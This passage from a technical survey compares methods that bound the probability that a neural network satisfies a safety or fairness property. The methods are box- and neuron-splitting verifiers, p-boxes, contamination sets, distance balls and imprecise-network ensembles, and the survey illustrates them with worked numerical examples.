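The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues covers the input space with boxes. It starts with one box, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, and then repeats four steps:

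1. Select the boxes with the highest probability under the input distribution.
2. Bound the network's output on each selected box. The experiments use CROWN, a method that encloses the output between two linear functions of the input.
3. If the property holds everywhere in a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it fails everywhere, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
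4. Cut each remaining selected box in two and put both halves back on the list.

The boxes counted in the lower bound contain only inputs that satisfy the property, and the boxes subtracted from the upper bound contain only inputs that violate it. The true probability therefore lies between the bounds after every round, so the user can stop at any time. The gap between the bounds comes entirely from the undecided boxes.

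The algorithm needs an exact formula for the probability of a box. Many distributions have one, including mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe dependence between inputs through conditional probabilities. Correlated normal inputs have no such formula, but they equal Ax + μ for some matrix A, vector μ and independent standard normal variables x. Boetius and colleagues therefore put this linear step in front of the network and split the space of x into boxes instead. Boxes can extend to infinity, so the analyst doesn't have to cut off the distribution's tails.

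In a case study on the robustness of ACAS Xu networks, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average. SpaceScanner, an earlier verifier that divides the inputs into polytopes, took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware. On small fairness problems that both tools solved, the algorithm took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for the specialised verifier FairSquare. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, because the implementation does not account for floating-point rounding. The proof that the bounds converge also requires every side of a box to be cut eventually, and the rule that worked best in practice does not ensure this.

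Li and colleagues keep the same three groups of boxes for normal inputs but choose the cuts differently. They run the network on sample points from the most probable undecided box and keep mainly the points whose outputs lie near the safety boundary. They then fit a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the data on one variable at a time, and use its leaves as the new boxes. CROWN still has to prove each box safe or unsafe, so an unlucky sample can slow the verification but cannot make the bounds wrong.

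On a version of aircraft network 3-6 with tanh activations, this method reached a width of 0.068 in 1,189 seconds. Always halving the longest side still left a width of 0.226 after 1,800 seconds. That baseline does not use the better cutting rule of Boetius and colleagues, so the test does not show which of the two published algorithms is faster.

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm can make the interval narrower than any chosen width if it runs until the total probability of the undecided boxes is below that width. In the experiments, it instead stopped once every undecided box had a probability of at most 0.00001. On network 1-6 the final width was 0.0153, so more than 1,500 undecided boxes remained.

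### Verifiers that split on neurons

ProbStar, the 2023 verifier used for comparison with DSZ, splits the input set whenever a ReLU unit could be either on or off, so that the network is linear on each piece. It estimates probabilities without guaranteeing bounds on them. When Li and colleagues reran it on network 1-6, it took 316 seconds to reach a width of 0.063. Their own method took 47 seconds to reach a width of 0.0153.

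*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) also splits on neurons, but only as needed to decide whether a property holds with at least a required probability. Each split creates one branch where the neuron's input is negative and one where it is not. For each branch, linear bounds give an inner polytope, which contains only inputs that belong to the branch and have the property, and an outer polytope, which contains all such inputs. The probabilities of the two polytopes bound the branch's contribution to the total probability, and the algorithm next splits the branch with the largest gap between its bounds.

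The example network shows why splitting on hidden units can work well. Once both units are split, the network is linear on each branch. The event y2 ≥ 2 becomes x1 ≥ 1 on the branch with both units on, and it cannot occur on any other branch, so the answer is exact after three splits. An algorithm that cuts the inputs into boxes never quite finishes, because some box always touches the line x1 = 1 from the left.

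Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound and always finishes for ReLU networks, provided the polytope probabilities are exact. In the experiments they estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the published answers are only probably sound, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

The tests checked whether a classification keeps its margin with probability at least 0.95 when normally distributed noise disturbs the input. With a limit of 120 seconds, one version of the method settled every instance for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 256 units, while the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues settled 23%. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, the method settled 48% and the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues settled 92%.

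### Bounds on the whole output distribution

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) bounds the entire CDF of the output instead of one probability. The method assumes a known input density on a bounded box. A ReLU network divides this box into polytopes on which it is linear, and the method cuts these into simplices, the counterparts of triangles in higher dimensions. It then bounds the density above and below with simpler functions and integrates both exactly. For other activations, such as tanh, it first bounds the network above and below with two ReLU networks.

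These bounds are guaranteed to contain the true cumulative distribution function (CDF), and they converge to it. On a small network with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and one noisy input, the upper and lower bounds were 0.013 apart on average. An estimate from 100 million samples fell outside the bounds at an average of 7 of 20 points. The tests had at most three random inputs, and Kofnov and colleagues list scaling to larger networks as future work.

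The result has the same form as a p-box, a lower and an upper CDF. Because the input distribution is fully known, only one CDF between these curves is correct, and the whole gap is approximation error.

The same integrals would also give valid bounds for an imprecise input, because they hold for every density between the two enclosing functions. Suppose x1 is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66. At every point beyond 1, the density is lowest when the standard deviation is 0.5 and highest when it is 0.66. Integrating these two densities over x1 ≥ 1 gives 0.023 and 0.065, the exact range of the probability that x1 ≥ 1. A p-box does not provide such limits on the density, because it usually allows atoms (single points with positive probability).

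### Weighing one division under many distributions

A proof that a box is safe says nothing about how often inputs fall in it. The proof stays valid when the input distribution changes, and only the weight of the box has to be computed again. Let S be the union of all boxes on which the property provably holds and V the union of all boxes on which it provably fails. Every input distribution P then satisfies

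P(S) ≤ probability of the property ≤ 1 − P(V)

For a set of distributions, the smallest value of P(S) is a lower bound on the probability that the network satisfies the property, and 1 minus the smallest value of P(V) is an upper bound. Computing these bounds doesn't require running the network or CROWN again.

In the example network, four cuts across x1, at 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.75, are enough to determine whether y2 ≥ 2 for every x1 outside the strip from 0.75 to 1. For x1 between 0.5 and 0.75, both hidden units have inputs in [−0.5, 1.75]. The upper edge of the ReLU relaxation gives y2 ≤ (7/9)(2·x1 + 1), which is at most 1.94, so the event cannot happen there. Similar bounds rule it out for every smaller x1. For x1 ≥ 1, both units are on and y2 = 2·x1, so the event always happens. Each further cut halves the undecided strip, which after ten cuts runs from 0.996 to 1.

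The table gives results for these two divisions under different assumptions about what is known of the input distribution. The rows for normal distributions place any probability outside the range at its edges, as in the published tests.

| Knowledge of x1 | Four cuts | Ten cuts | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−2, 2] | 0.25 to 0.313 | 0.25 to 0.251 | 0.25 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.66 | 0.065 to 0.128 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.065 |
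| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 to 0.66 | 0.023 to 0.128 | 0.023 to 0.066 | 0.023 to 0.065 |
| Normal, mean 0 to 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 to 0.66 | 0.023 to 0.352 | 0.023 to 0.226 | 0.023 to 0.224 |
| Range [−2, 2] and mean 0 | 0 to 0.727 | 0 to 0.668 | 0 to 0.667 |
| Range [−2, 2] only | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

With a standard deviation of exactly 0.66, ten cuts give an interval only 0.001 wide. The interval is correct, and more cuts would narrow it further, but it doesn't show how much the probability would change if the assumed distribution were slightly wrong. A standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.023. If the mean could be as high as 0.5, the probability could reach 0.224, more than three times the value under the single distribution.

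### Conditions for reusing a division

Joining the boxes before bounding their probability gives a tighter result than adding their separate bounds. The event is impossible in three of the boxes from the first four cuts, which together cover x1 from −2 to 0.75. In the p-box for standard deviations between 0.5 and 0.66, their separate lower probabilities are 0.5, 0.276 and 0.031. Using their sum gives an upper bound of 0.194 on the event's probability, compared with 0.128 for the joined region. The sum is valid but loose, because each box's probability is lowest under a different distribution.

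Joining also prevents double counting, which would make the bounds unsound. Neighbouring boxes share a face, which has probability 0 whenever the inputs have a density. But a p-box can include distributions that give the face positive probability, and adding the two boxes' probabilities would then count the face's probability twice.

With several inputs, the joined region is rarely a box. The analyst can then slice each input's p-box into focal elements, combine them into boxes as in DSZ, and compare each combined box with the stored division. Boxes entirely inside S count towards the lower bound, and all boxes except those entirely inside V count towards the upper bound. This still requires one comparison for each combination of slices, but a comparison takes much less computation than propagating a zonotope.

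A division can be valid for a new distribution and still give loose bounds. The algorithms of Boetius et al. and Li et al. both refine the most probable boxes first, so regions that were improbable under the original distribution stay coarsely divided. If a new distribution gives those regions more probability, the gap between the lower and upper bounds widens. For a known set of distributions, the algorithm could instead first refine the boxes with the highest upper probability over that set.

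Li and colleagues also start from a bounded region that holds more than 99.999% of the original distribution. For one normal input with standard deviation 0.5, a region holding 99.999% of the probability extends 2.2 on either side of the mean. If the standard deviation is really 0.66, the probability outside that region is about 0.0008 instead of 0.00001, and the new upper bound has to include it. The bound also has to include the pieces that ProbStar drops for having a probability below 0.00001, since another distribution may make them much more likely.

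### Neurons and dependence

Reweighing is harder for methods that split on neurons. The inner and outer polytopes of Wang and Tsiotras remain correct for every distribution on the range where the linear bounds hold. But separate p-boxes for the inputs give no formula for the probability of a tilted polytope, and samples from one distribution can't be used to estimate that probability under the others. The analyst could cover the polytopes with focal boxes, since it is easy to check whether a box satisfies a list of linear inequalities. With 784 inputs, though, this would take far too many boxes, and splitting on neurons works best on networks of that size.

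Correlated normal inputs cause a similar difficulty. The linear step Ax + μ maps a box for x to a tilted region of the original inputs. The proof still holds on that region, but the region's probability under a different correlation again has no simple formula.

Even when the regions are boxes, their weights also depend on how the inputs vary together. Suppose x1 and x2 are normal with means of 0 and standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.33. For y2 ≥ 2 and y1 ≤ −1 to both hold, x1 must be at least 1 and x2 at least 0.5. The probability that both hold is 0.0042 if the inputs are independent, but it can be anything from 0 to 0.065 if their dependence is unknown.

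Bounds on quantities that combine several probabilities lose precision for another reason. In the fairness problem, Boetius and colleagues bound each group's approval rate and divide one by the other. With a set of distributions, this method could pair the lowest rate for one group with the highest for the other, even if no single distribution in the set produces both. The resulting bound on the ratio is valid but may be too pessimistic.

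### Running a verifier at many parameter values

An alternative to p-boxes is to run a one-distribution verifier several times with different means and standard deviations. Two runs are enough for y2 ≥ 2. This event is equivalent to x1 ≥ 1, and as long as the mean is below 1, its probability rises with both the mean and the standard deviation. The probability is therefore lowest when both parameters are at their minimum and highest when both are at their maximum.

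Without such an argument, the runs cover only the values tried. The event 2 ≤ y2 ≤ 3 holds when x1 is between 1 and 1.5. Let x1 be normal with standard deviation 0.5 and a mean anywhere from 0.5 to 2. The probability of the event is 0.383 at a mean of 1.25 but 0.136 at both ends of the range, so runs at the ends alone would not show how much the mean matters.

A continuity bound can close the gaps between runs. If the mean of a normal distribution shifts by d, the probability of any event changes by at most

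2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1

where σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal CDF. Sixteen runs, at steps of 0.1 from 0.5 to 2, leave every mean within 0.05 of a tested value. The formula then gives a margin of 0.040. The highest of the sixteen results is 0.381, so the probability is at most 0.421 for every mean in the range, which is a valid bound and not far from the true maximum of 0.383.

However, the margin is a fixed amount, so this approach needs many runs when the event is rare. Reducing the margin to 0.00001 would take about 60,000 runs for this one parameter. With five uncertain means, even sixteen values each would take about a million runs, and the margins for the five inputs would add up.

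Reusing one division takes much less computation, because trying another mean then only requires recalculating the box probabilities. Interval arithmetic on the normal CDF can also cover a range of means at once. This approach is more precise than replacing the normals with their p-box, which can widen the bounds considerably for events with two thresholds. An engineer who has good reason to believe that the inputs are normal should therefore keep the normal family.

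Often the input distribution has no known parametric family, so there is no short list of parameters to try. This happens when the available information is a confidence band from samples or a known range and mean, or when a sensor offset may vary with the noise. A p-box covers all of these cases.

### Implausible distributions

A p-box contains implausible distributions, such as a bell curve with its centre missing. Including them can only widen the bounds. If the upper probability of failure still meets the requirement, the requirement also holds for every plausible distribution in the p-box.

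The objection matters when the requirement falls between the two bounds. Suppose the probability that y2 ≥ 2 must be at most 0.1. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66, the upper probability is 0.065 and the network passes. If the mean can be as high as 0.5, the bounds are 0.023 and 0.224, so they don't settle whether the network passes. A one-distribution verifier can then test a plausible distribution near the upper end, such as one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.66. It returns about 0.224, so the failure does not depend on an implausible distribution in the p-box. To meet the requirement without changing the network, the engineer would have to show that the mean is at most 0.15.

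The bounds can also show which measurement would narrow the range more. When both parameters are uncertain, the exact range is 0.20 wide. Learning the mean exactly would reduce the width to at most 0.07, whatever the mean turned out to be, while learning the standard deviation exactly would leave a width of at least 0.13.

An answer of [0, 1] may be correct, as it is for y2 ≥ 2 when the engineer knows only the range of x1. But it can also result from a poor method, as in the plain DSI analysis of uniform inputs with unknown dependence.

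### Separating the two parts of a gap

Rerunning the verifier can show how much of the gap between the bounds comes from the inputs and how much from the method. The analyst first replaces the p-boxes with precise distributions that lie inside them, keeping the grid the same. The dependence assumption also stays the same unless it was left open, in which case the analyst has to choose a precise one. Any gap that remains is approximation error. The analyst then returns to the original p-boxes and repeats the calculation on a finer grid. If the gap narrows, the amount by which it narrows was also approximation error.

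Verifying under a single distribution gives only a rough estimate of how much of the interval's width comes from input imprecision, because the approximation error depends on how much probability that distribution puts in the undecided strip. In the example, with four cuts and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66, the interval is 0.105 wide. Fixing the standard deviation at 0.66 reduces the width to 0.063, a difference of 0.042, which is the correct contribution from input imprecision here. Fixing it at 0.5 reduces the width to 0.044, which would put the contribution at 0.061.

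Two precise runs give limits that are certain. The true upper probability is at least the proven lower bound for any distribution in the set, and the true lower probability is at most the proven upper bound for any such distribution. The best choices are distributions likely to produce the extremes, here standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.5:

| Cuts | True lower probability | True upper probability | Input imprecision |
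|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.023 to 0.067 | 0.065 to 0.128 | 0 to 0.105 |
| Ten | 0.0228 to 0.0232 | 0.0649 to 0.0656 | about 0.042 to 0.043 |

Four cuts are not enough to tell whether the uncertain standard deviation matters. After ten, nearly the whole gap between the bounds comes from uncertainty about the inputs, so narrowing it meaningfully would take better data rather than more computation.

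Refining the grid alone can mislead, because some methods, such as the plain DSI analysis, stop improving while their bounds are still wide. Someone who saw only that the interval had stopped shrinking might attribute the remaining width to imprecise inputs. The run with precise inputs rules this out, because its bounds are still wide.

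## Other sets of distributions: contamination, distance balls and learned ensembles

A p-box is one way to guard against a wrong input distribution. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) states the verification problem for any set of input distributions, and the network passes if it meets the requirement under every distribution in the set. Several common sets contain a reference distribution P0, such as the one a user gives to a branch-and-bound verifier, and distributions that differ from it in a limited way. Below, A is the set of inputs that violate the property, and p = P0(A) is its probability under the reference distribution.

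### Contamination

In a contamination set, an input comes from P0 with probability 1 − e and from an unknown distribution Q with probability e. Q can be anything, so it could describe faulty sensors, fog or an opponent who picks the worst input. The violation probability is (1 − e)p + e·Q(A), and Q(A) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so

(1 − e)p ≤ P(A) ≤ (1 − e)p + e

With p = 0.01 and e = 0.05, the bounds are 0.0095 and 0.0595. If a verifier returns only an interval for p, the lower bound uses the interval's lower end and the upper bound uses its upper end.

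This takes no further verifier runs and allows any dependence between the inputs drawn from Q. But unless the verifier proves that A is empty, the upper bound is at least e, however well the network performs under the reference. To meet a limit of 0.00001, an engineer would need evidence that the reference describes all but one input in 100,000.

For a single input with reference CDF F0, every contaminated distribution lies in the p-box with curves (1 − e)F0 and (1 − e)F0 + e. Replacing the contamination set with this box loses precision for events with two thresholds, as it does for a family of normals. In the example network, 2 ≤ y2 ≤ 3 holds when x1 is between 1 and 1.5, which has probability 0.125 if x1 is uniform on [−2, 2]. With e = 0.05, the contamination set bounds this probability between 0.119 and 0.169, and the box bounds it between 0.069 and 0.169. The box's lower bound is lower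 because contamination removes at most a fraction e of an event's probability, while the box includes distributions that remove more.

### Total variation balls

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the true distribution P is within distance r of P0, P(A) is between p − r and p + r, cut off at 0 and 1. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the bounds are 0 and 0.06. A ball of radius e contains the whole contamination set, so its bounds are never narrower than that set's bounds.

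The continuity bound for normal distributions, 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, is the total variation distance between two normals with standard deviation σ whose means differ by d. Shifting the mean of one input by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.04. If several independent inputs each shift by this amount, d is the Euclidean length of the vector of shifts. The distance rises to 0.09 for five inputs and 0.84 for the 784 pixels of a small image.

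Total variation also does not measure how far probability moves. If a sensor starts rounding its readings to two decimals, every reading changes by at most 0.005, but the total variation distance from the original continuous distribution is 1, the largest possible. A ball large enough to include the rounded distribution gives bounds of 0 and 1 for every event.

### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance does account for how far probability moves. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, define it using pairings, which are joint distributions of two inputs X0 and X, where X0 follows P0 and X follows P. The distance is the smallest average gap between X0 and X over all pairings.

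A short argument turns a Wasserstein radius r into a bound on P(A). Take a pairing whose average gap is at most r, and choose any t above 0. If X violates the property, one of two things must be true: X0 is within t of A, or the gap between X0 and X exceeds t. By Markov's inequality, a gap above t has probability at most r/t. Writing A_t for the set A enlarged by t on all sides,

P(A) ≤ P0(A_t) + r/t

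The bound holds for every t, so the analyst can choose the t that makes it smallest. A larger t reduces the second term but increases the first.

In the example network, with x1 uniform on [−2, 2], the event y2 ≥ 2 is the same as x1 ≥ 1. Enlarging it by t gives x1 ≥ 1 − t, which has probability 0.25 + t/4. With r = 0.01, the sum 0.25 + t/4 + 0.01/t is smallest at t = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. The exact upper probability comes from moving the probability closest to the event first. Moving everything between 1 − s and 1 to the point 1 gives an average distance of s²/8 over the whole distribution, so a limit of 0.01 allows s = 0.283. This adds 0.071 to the probability, for a total of 0.321.

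That increase is large for an average movement of 0.01 because the ball includes distributions in which all the movement happens right next to the unsafe region. Shifting the whole distribution by 0.01 would add only 0.0025.

A different argument removes the excess in the first bound. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the worst average loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius r, using a certified limit L on how much the loss changes per unit of distance between inputs. The average loss then rises by at most L·r. The violation indicator has no such limit because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of A. It can be replaced by a ramp that equals 1 on A and falls steadily to 0 at distance t. The ramp has slope 1/t and is never below the indicator, so an upper bound on its average also bounds the violation probability. In the example, the ramp's average under P0 is 0.25 +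 t/8. Adding r/t and choosing t = 0.283 gives 0.321, which is the exact value.

### Reducing a joint shift to one score

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a ball with two parameters. They prove that every distribution in it arises from P0 in two steps: move each input by at most t, then move a fraction s of the probability anywhere at all. With t = 0, this is the total variation ball. For any values of the parameters,

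P(A) ≤ P0(A_t) + s

The argument for Wasserstein balls shows that a ball of radius r lies inside this one whenever s = r/t.

Aolaritei and colleagues then bound the distribution of a score, a single number computed from the data, over the ball. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance, a shift in the data distribution with parameters t and s produces a shift in the score's distribution with parameters kt and s. If F is the score's CDF under the reference distribution, then the score's CDF under any shifted distribution lies between F(q − kt) − s and F(q + kt) + s at each point q. These two curves form a p-box for the score, however many inputs the network has.

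For a classifier of 784-pixel images, the score could be the margin between the correct class and the runner-up. Suppose 3% of the reference images have a margin of kt or less, and s = 0.01. The error rate is then at most 4% for every distribution in the ball. If the 3% was estimated from 1,000 independent sample images, the confidence band adds 4.3 percentage points, and the limit becomes 8.3% with 95% confidence. A verifier also has to prove the value of k for the network.

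Aolaritei and colleagues apply this to conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a limit on a model's error score that a new score stays within with a chosen probability, such as 95%. To make the limit hold for every distribution in the ball, they use the 0.95 + s quantile of the held-out scores instead of the 0.95 quantile and add the largest local change in the score. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same correction for safe planning. The 95% is an average over possible sets of held-out examples, so the probability can be lower for a particular set. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens the result so that, with high probability, it holds for the set actually drawn.

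### A simulated test of a Wasserstein guarantee

Pantazis and Chong use sampled trajectories to estimate sets that a moving system should stay inside over 25 time steps. They fit the sets to trajectories perturbed by up to a distance R. With a chosen confidence, they bound the probability that a perturbed trajectory leaves the sets. For any distribution within Wasserstein distance r, the bound rises by r/R, as in the argument above.

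Their test system has two state variables and one tanh term, so it resembles a single neuron more than a trained network. In each of five experiments, they fitted the sets to 1,000 trajectories, then drew 3,000 more from a distribution with slightly different means and about 5% more spread. They calculated that r = 0.0243 was enough to cover this change. The share of trajectories that left the sets was always below the theoretical limit, whether the sets were balls, ellipsoids or zonotopes.

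A loose limit would make the test hard to fail. In another simulation, Pantazis and Chong perturbed the states by up to 0.03. If R was also 0.03 here, r/R alone would be 0.81. A larger R would lower this term, but the sets would have to grow to contain the more strongly perturbed trajectories.

### Imprecise Neural Networks

All the methods so far need either a network that a verifier can analyse or a score with a known slope. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024) treat the system as a black box in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*. They run a simulator from chosen starting states, record a performance value for each run, and train neural networks to predict that value.

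An Imprecise Neural Network is an ensemble of such predictors. At each starting state, the highest prediction is the upper estimate of performance and the lowest is the lower estimate. The gap between them measures uncertainty, on the reasoning that networks with different random starting weights tend to give different predictions where there was no training data. The training loss penalises observed values outside the two estimates and adds the gap multiplied by a small constant β, so that the estimates do not simply spread apart.

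Active learning chooses which runs to simulate:

1. Train the ensemble on an initial set of runs.
2. Use the neural network verifier Sherlock to find the starting state where the gap is largest.
3. Simulate 200 runs from a small box around that state.
4. Retrain the ensemble and repeat, 20 times in all.

Sherlock then finds the minimum of the lower estimate, and subtracting a margin λβ from it gives a lower limit on performance. Sherlock's answers are proofs about the ensemble, which is linked to the simulated system only statistically.

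The guarantee covers a contamination set whose reference distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions, one on each explored region, including the whole set of starting states. For every distribution in the set, performance lies between the lower estimate minus λβ and the upper estimate plus λβ with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, which is 95% for λ = 20. In the proof, when the loss is fully optimised, the average overshoot on each side is β/2, so by Markov's inequality the probability of an overshoot above λβ is at most 1/(2λ) on each side.

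The 95% figure holds only if training reaches the optimum of a loss that takes the worst case over the whole set of distributions. The procedure doesn't check whether a few thousand runs and three small networks achieve this. A p-box verifier's bounds don't depend on such training.

Dutta and colleagues also state that the set of distributions includes the uniform distribution on all starting states, but whether it does depends on the weights in the mixture. If 21 regions have equal weight and contamination is 5%, every distribution in the set gives each explored box a probability of at least 0.045. A box half as wide as the set of starting states in each of 29 dimensions fills only about two billionths of that set. The uniform distribution would therefore give the box a probability far below 0.045 and would be excluded.

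### What the ensemble experiments found

The experiments used ten simulated robots with neural network controllers and between 4 and 47 input dimensions. Performance was measured as the average reward over a run. Dutta and colleagues checked the lower limits against 20,000 uniformly drawn starting states per robot, and at least 99.1% of runs exceeded the limit in every case. The limits showed no obvious trend as β increased. For the Half-Cheetah robot, the limit rose from 3.97 to 9.1 and then fell to 8.71 as β rose from 0.0001 to 0.01.

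A second test compared the ensemble with a distance-ball method on shifted inputs. The calibration data came from the mixture of explored regions and the test data from the uniform distribution. Ordinary conformal prediction makes no allowance for the shift. Robust conformal prediction covers an f-divergence ball, which limits how much the ratio of two densities can vary and cannot add probability where the reference has none. The target coverage was 95%. Each cell below gives the share of test values inside the predicted interval, then the interval's width:

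| Robot (inputs) | Ordinary conformal | Robust conformal, radius 0.02 | Imprecise Neural Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum (4) | 100%, 0.0012 | 97%, 0.0012 | 100%, 0.042 |
| Reacher (8) | 91%, 0.033 | 97%, 0.036 | 100%, 0.085 |
| Hopper (12) | 97%, 2.9 | 98%, 3.3 | 100%, 2.5 |
| Ant (29) | 94%, 3.2 | 97%, 4.1 | 100%, 4.3 |
| Humanoid (47) | 98%, 2.7 | 97%, 3.0 | 99%, 2.8 |

Ordinary conformal prediction missed the target on six of the ten robots. The ball of radius 0.02 reached it on all ten, and its intervals were narrower than the ensemble's on seven. Dutta and colleagues emphasise that their method doesn't require the size of the shift in advance, which is an advantage when nobody can justify a radius. But the user still has to choose β and λ, which can largely determine the intervals' width. The margins alone make every interval at least 2λβ = 0.04 wide, which is nearly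 the full width of the Inverted Pendulum's interval.

Finding the most uncertain state took an average of 1.3 seconds for the Inverted Pendulum and 127 seconds for Ant on a machine with 96 cores. Humanoid has more inputs than Ant but took 31 seconds, so running time depends less directly on the number of inputs than it does for a p-box grid.

### Choosing a set

The methods differ in what the user must supply and in what kind of guarantee comes back:

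| Set | What the user must know | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-boxes | Two curves per input and how the inputs may depend on each other | Proof for a known network | One propagation for each combination of slices |
| Contamination | A reference and the share of inputs it misses | As sound as the bounds on p | One run under the reference |
| Distance ball | A reference and a radius | As sound as the reference bound and the radius | One run, often with an enlarged unsafe set |
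| Learned ensemble | A simulator and a set of starting states | Statistical, if training succeeds | Thousands of simulations and repeated searches |

P-boxes are hard to beat when the engineer has a separate error model for each of a few inputs. Suppose x1 is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66, and the question is again whether y2 ≥ 2. Each set below is just large enough to contain all these normals, given its reference:

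| Set | Size | P(y2 ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| P-box | – | 0.023 to 0.065 |
| Total variation ball around standard deviation 0.58 | 0.072 | 0 to 0.114 |
| Wasserstein ball around standard deviation 0.58 | 0.064 | 0 to 0.230 |
| Contamination of standard deviation 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.017 to 0.260 |

The p-box gives the exact range here, while the other sets include distributions that put the whole change on the event. P-boxes can also leave the dependence between inputs unspecified, as in the method of Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues, whereas a small ball around independent inputs excludes strong dependence. For example, if x1 and x2 always have the same level, their joint distribution is at total variation distance 1 from the independent one.

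For images and other data with hundreds of related inputs, separate boxes take too much computation to propagate and describe the changes poorly. A new camera or hospital alters many pixels together, and a distance ball can cover such a shift with a reference sample and one or two numbers, but those numbers are hard to measure. In d dimensions, with d above 2, halving the typical Wasserstein distance between a sample and the distribution it came from takes about 2^d times as much data. For five inputs that is 32 times as much, compared with four times to halve the width of the band around a single CDF. With 784 pixels, the analyst cannot establish a useful radius for the inputs from data alone, and has to assume one or measure the shift in a one-dimensional score.
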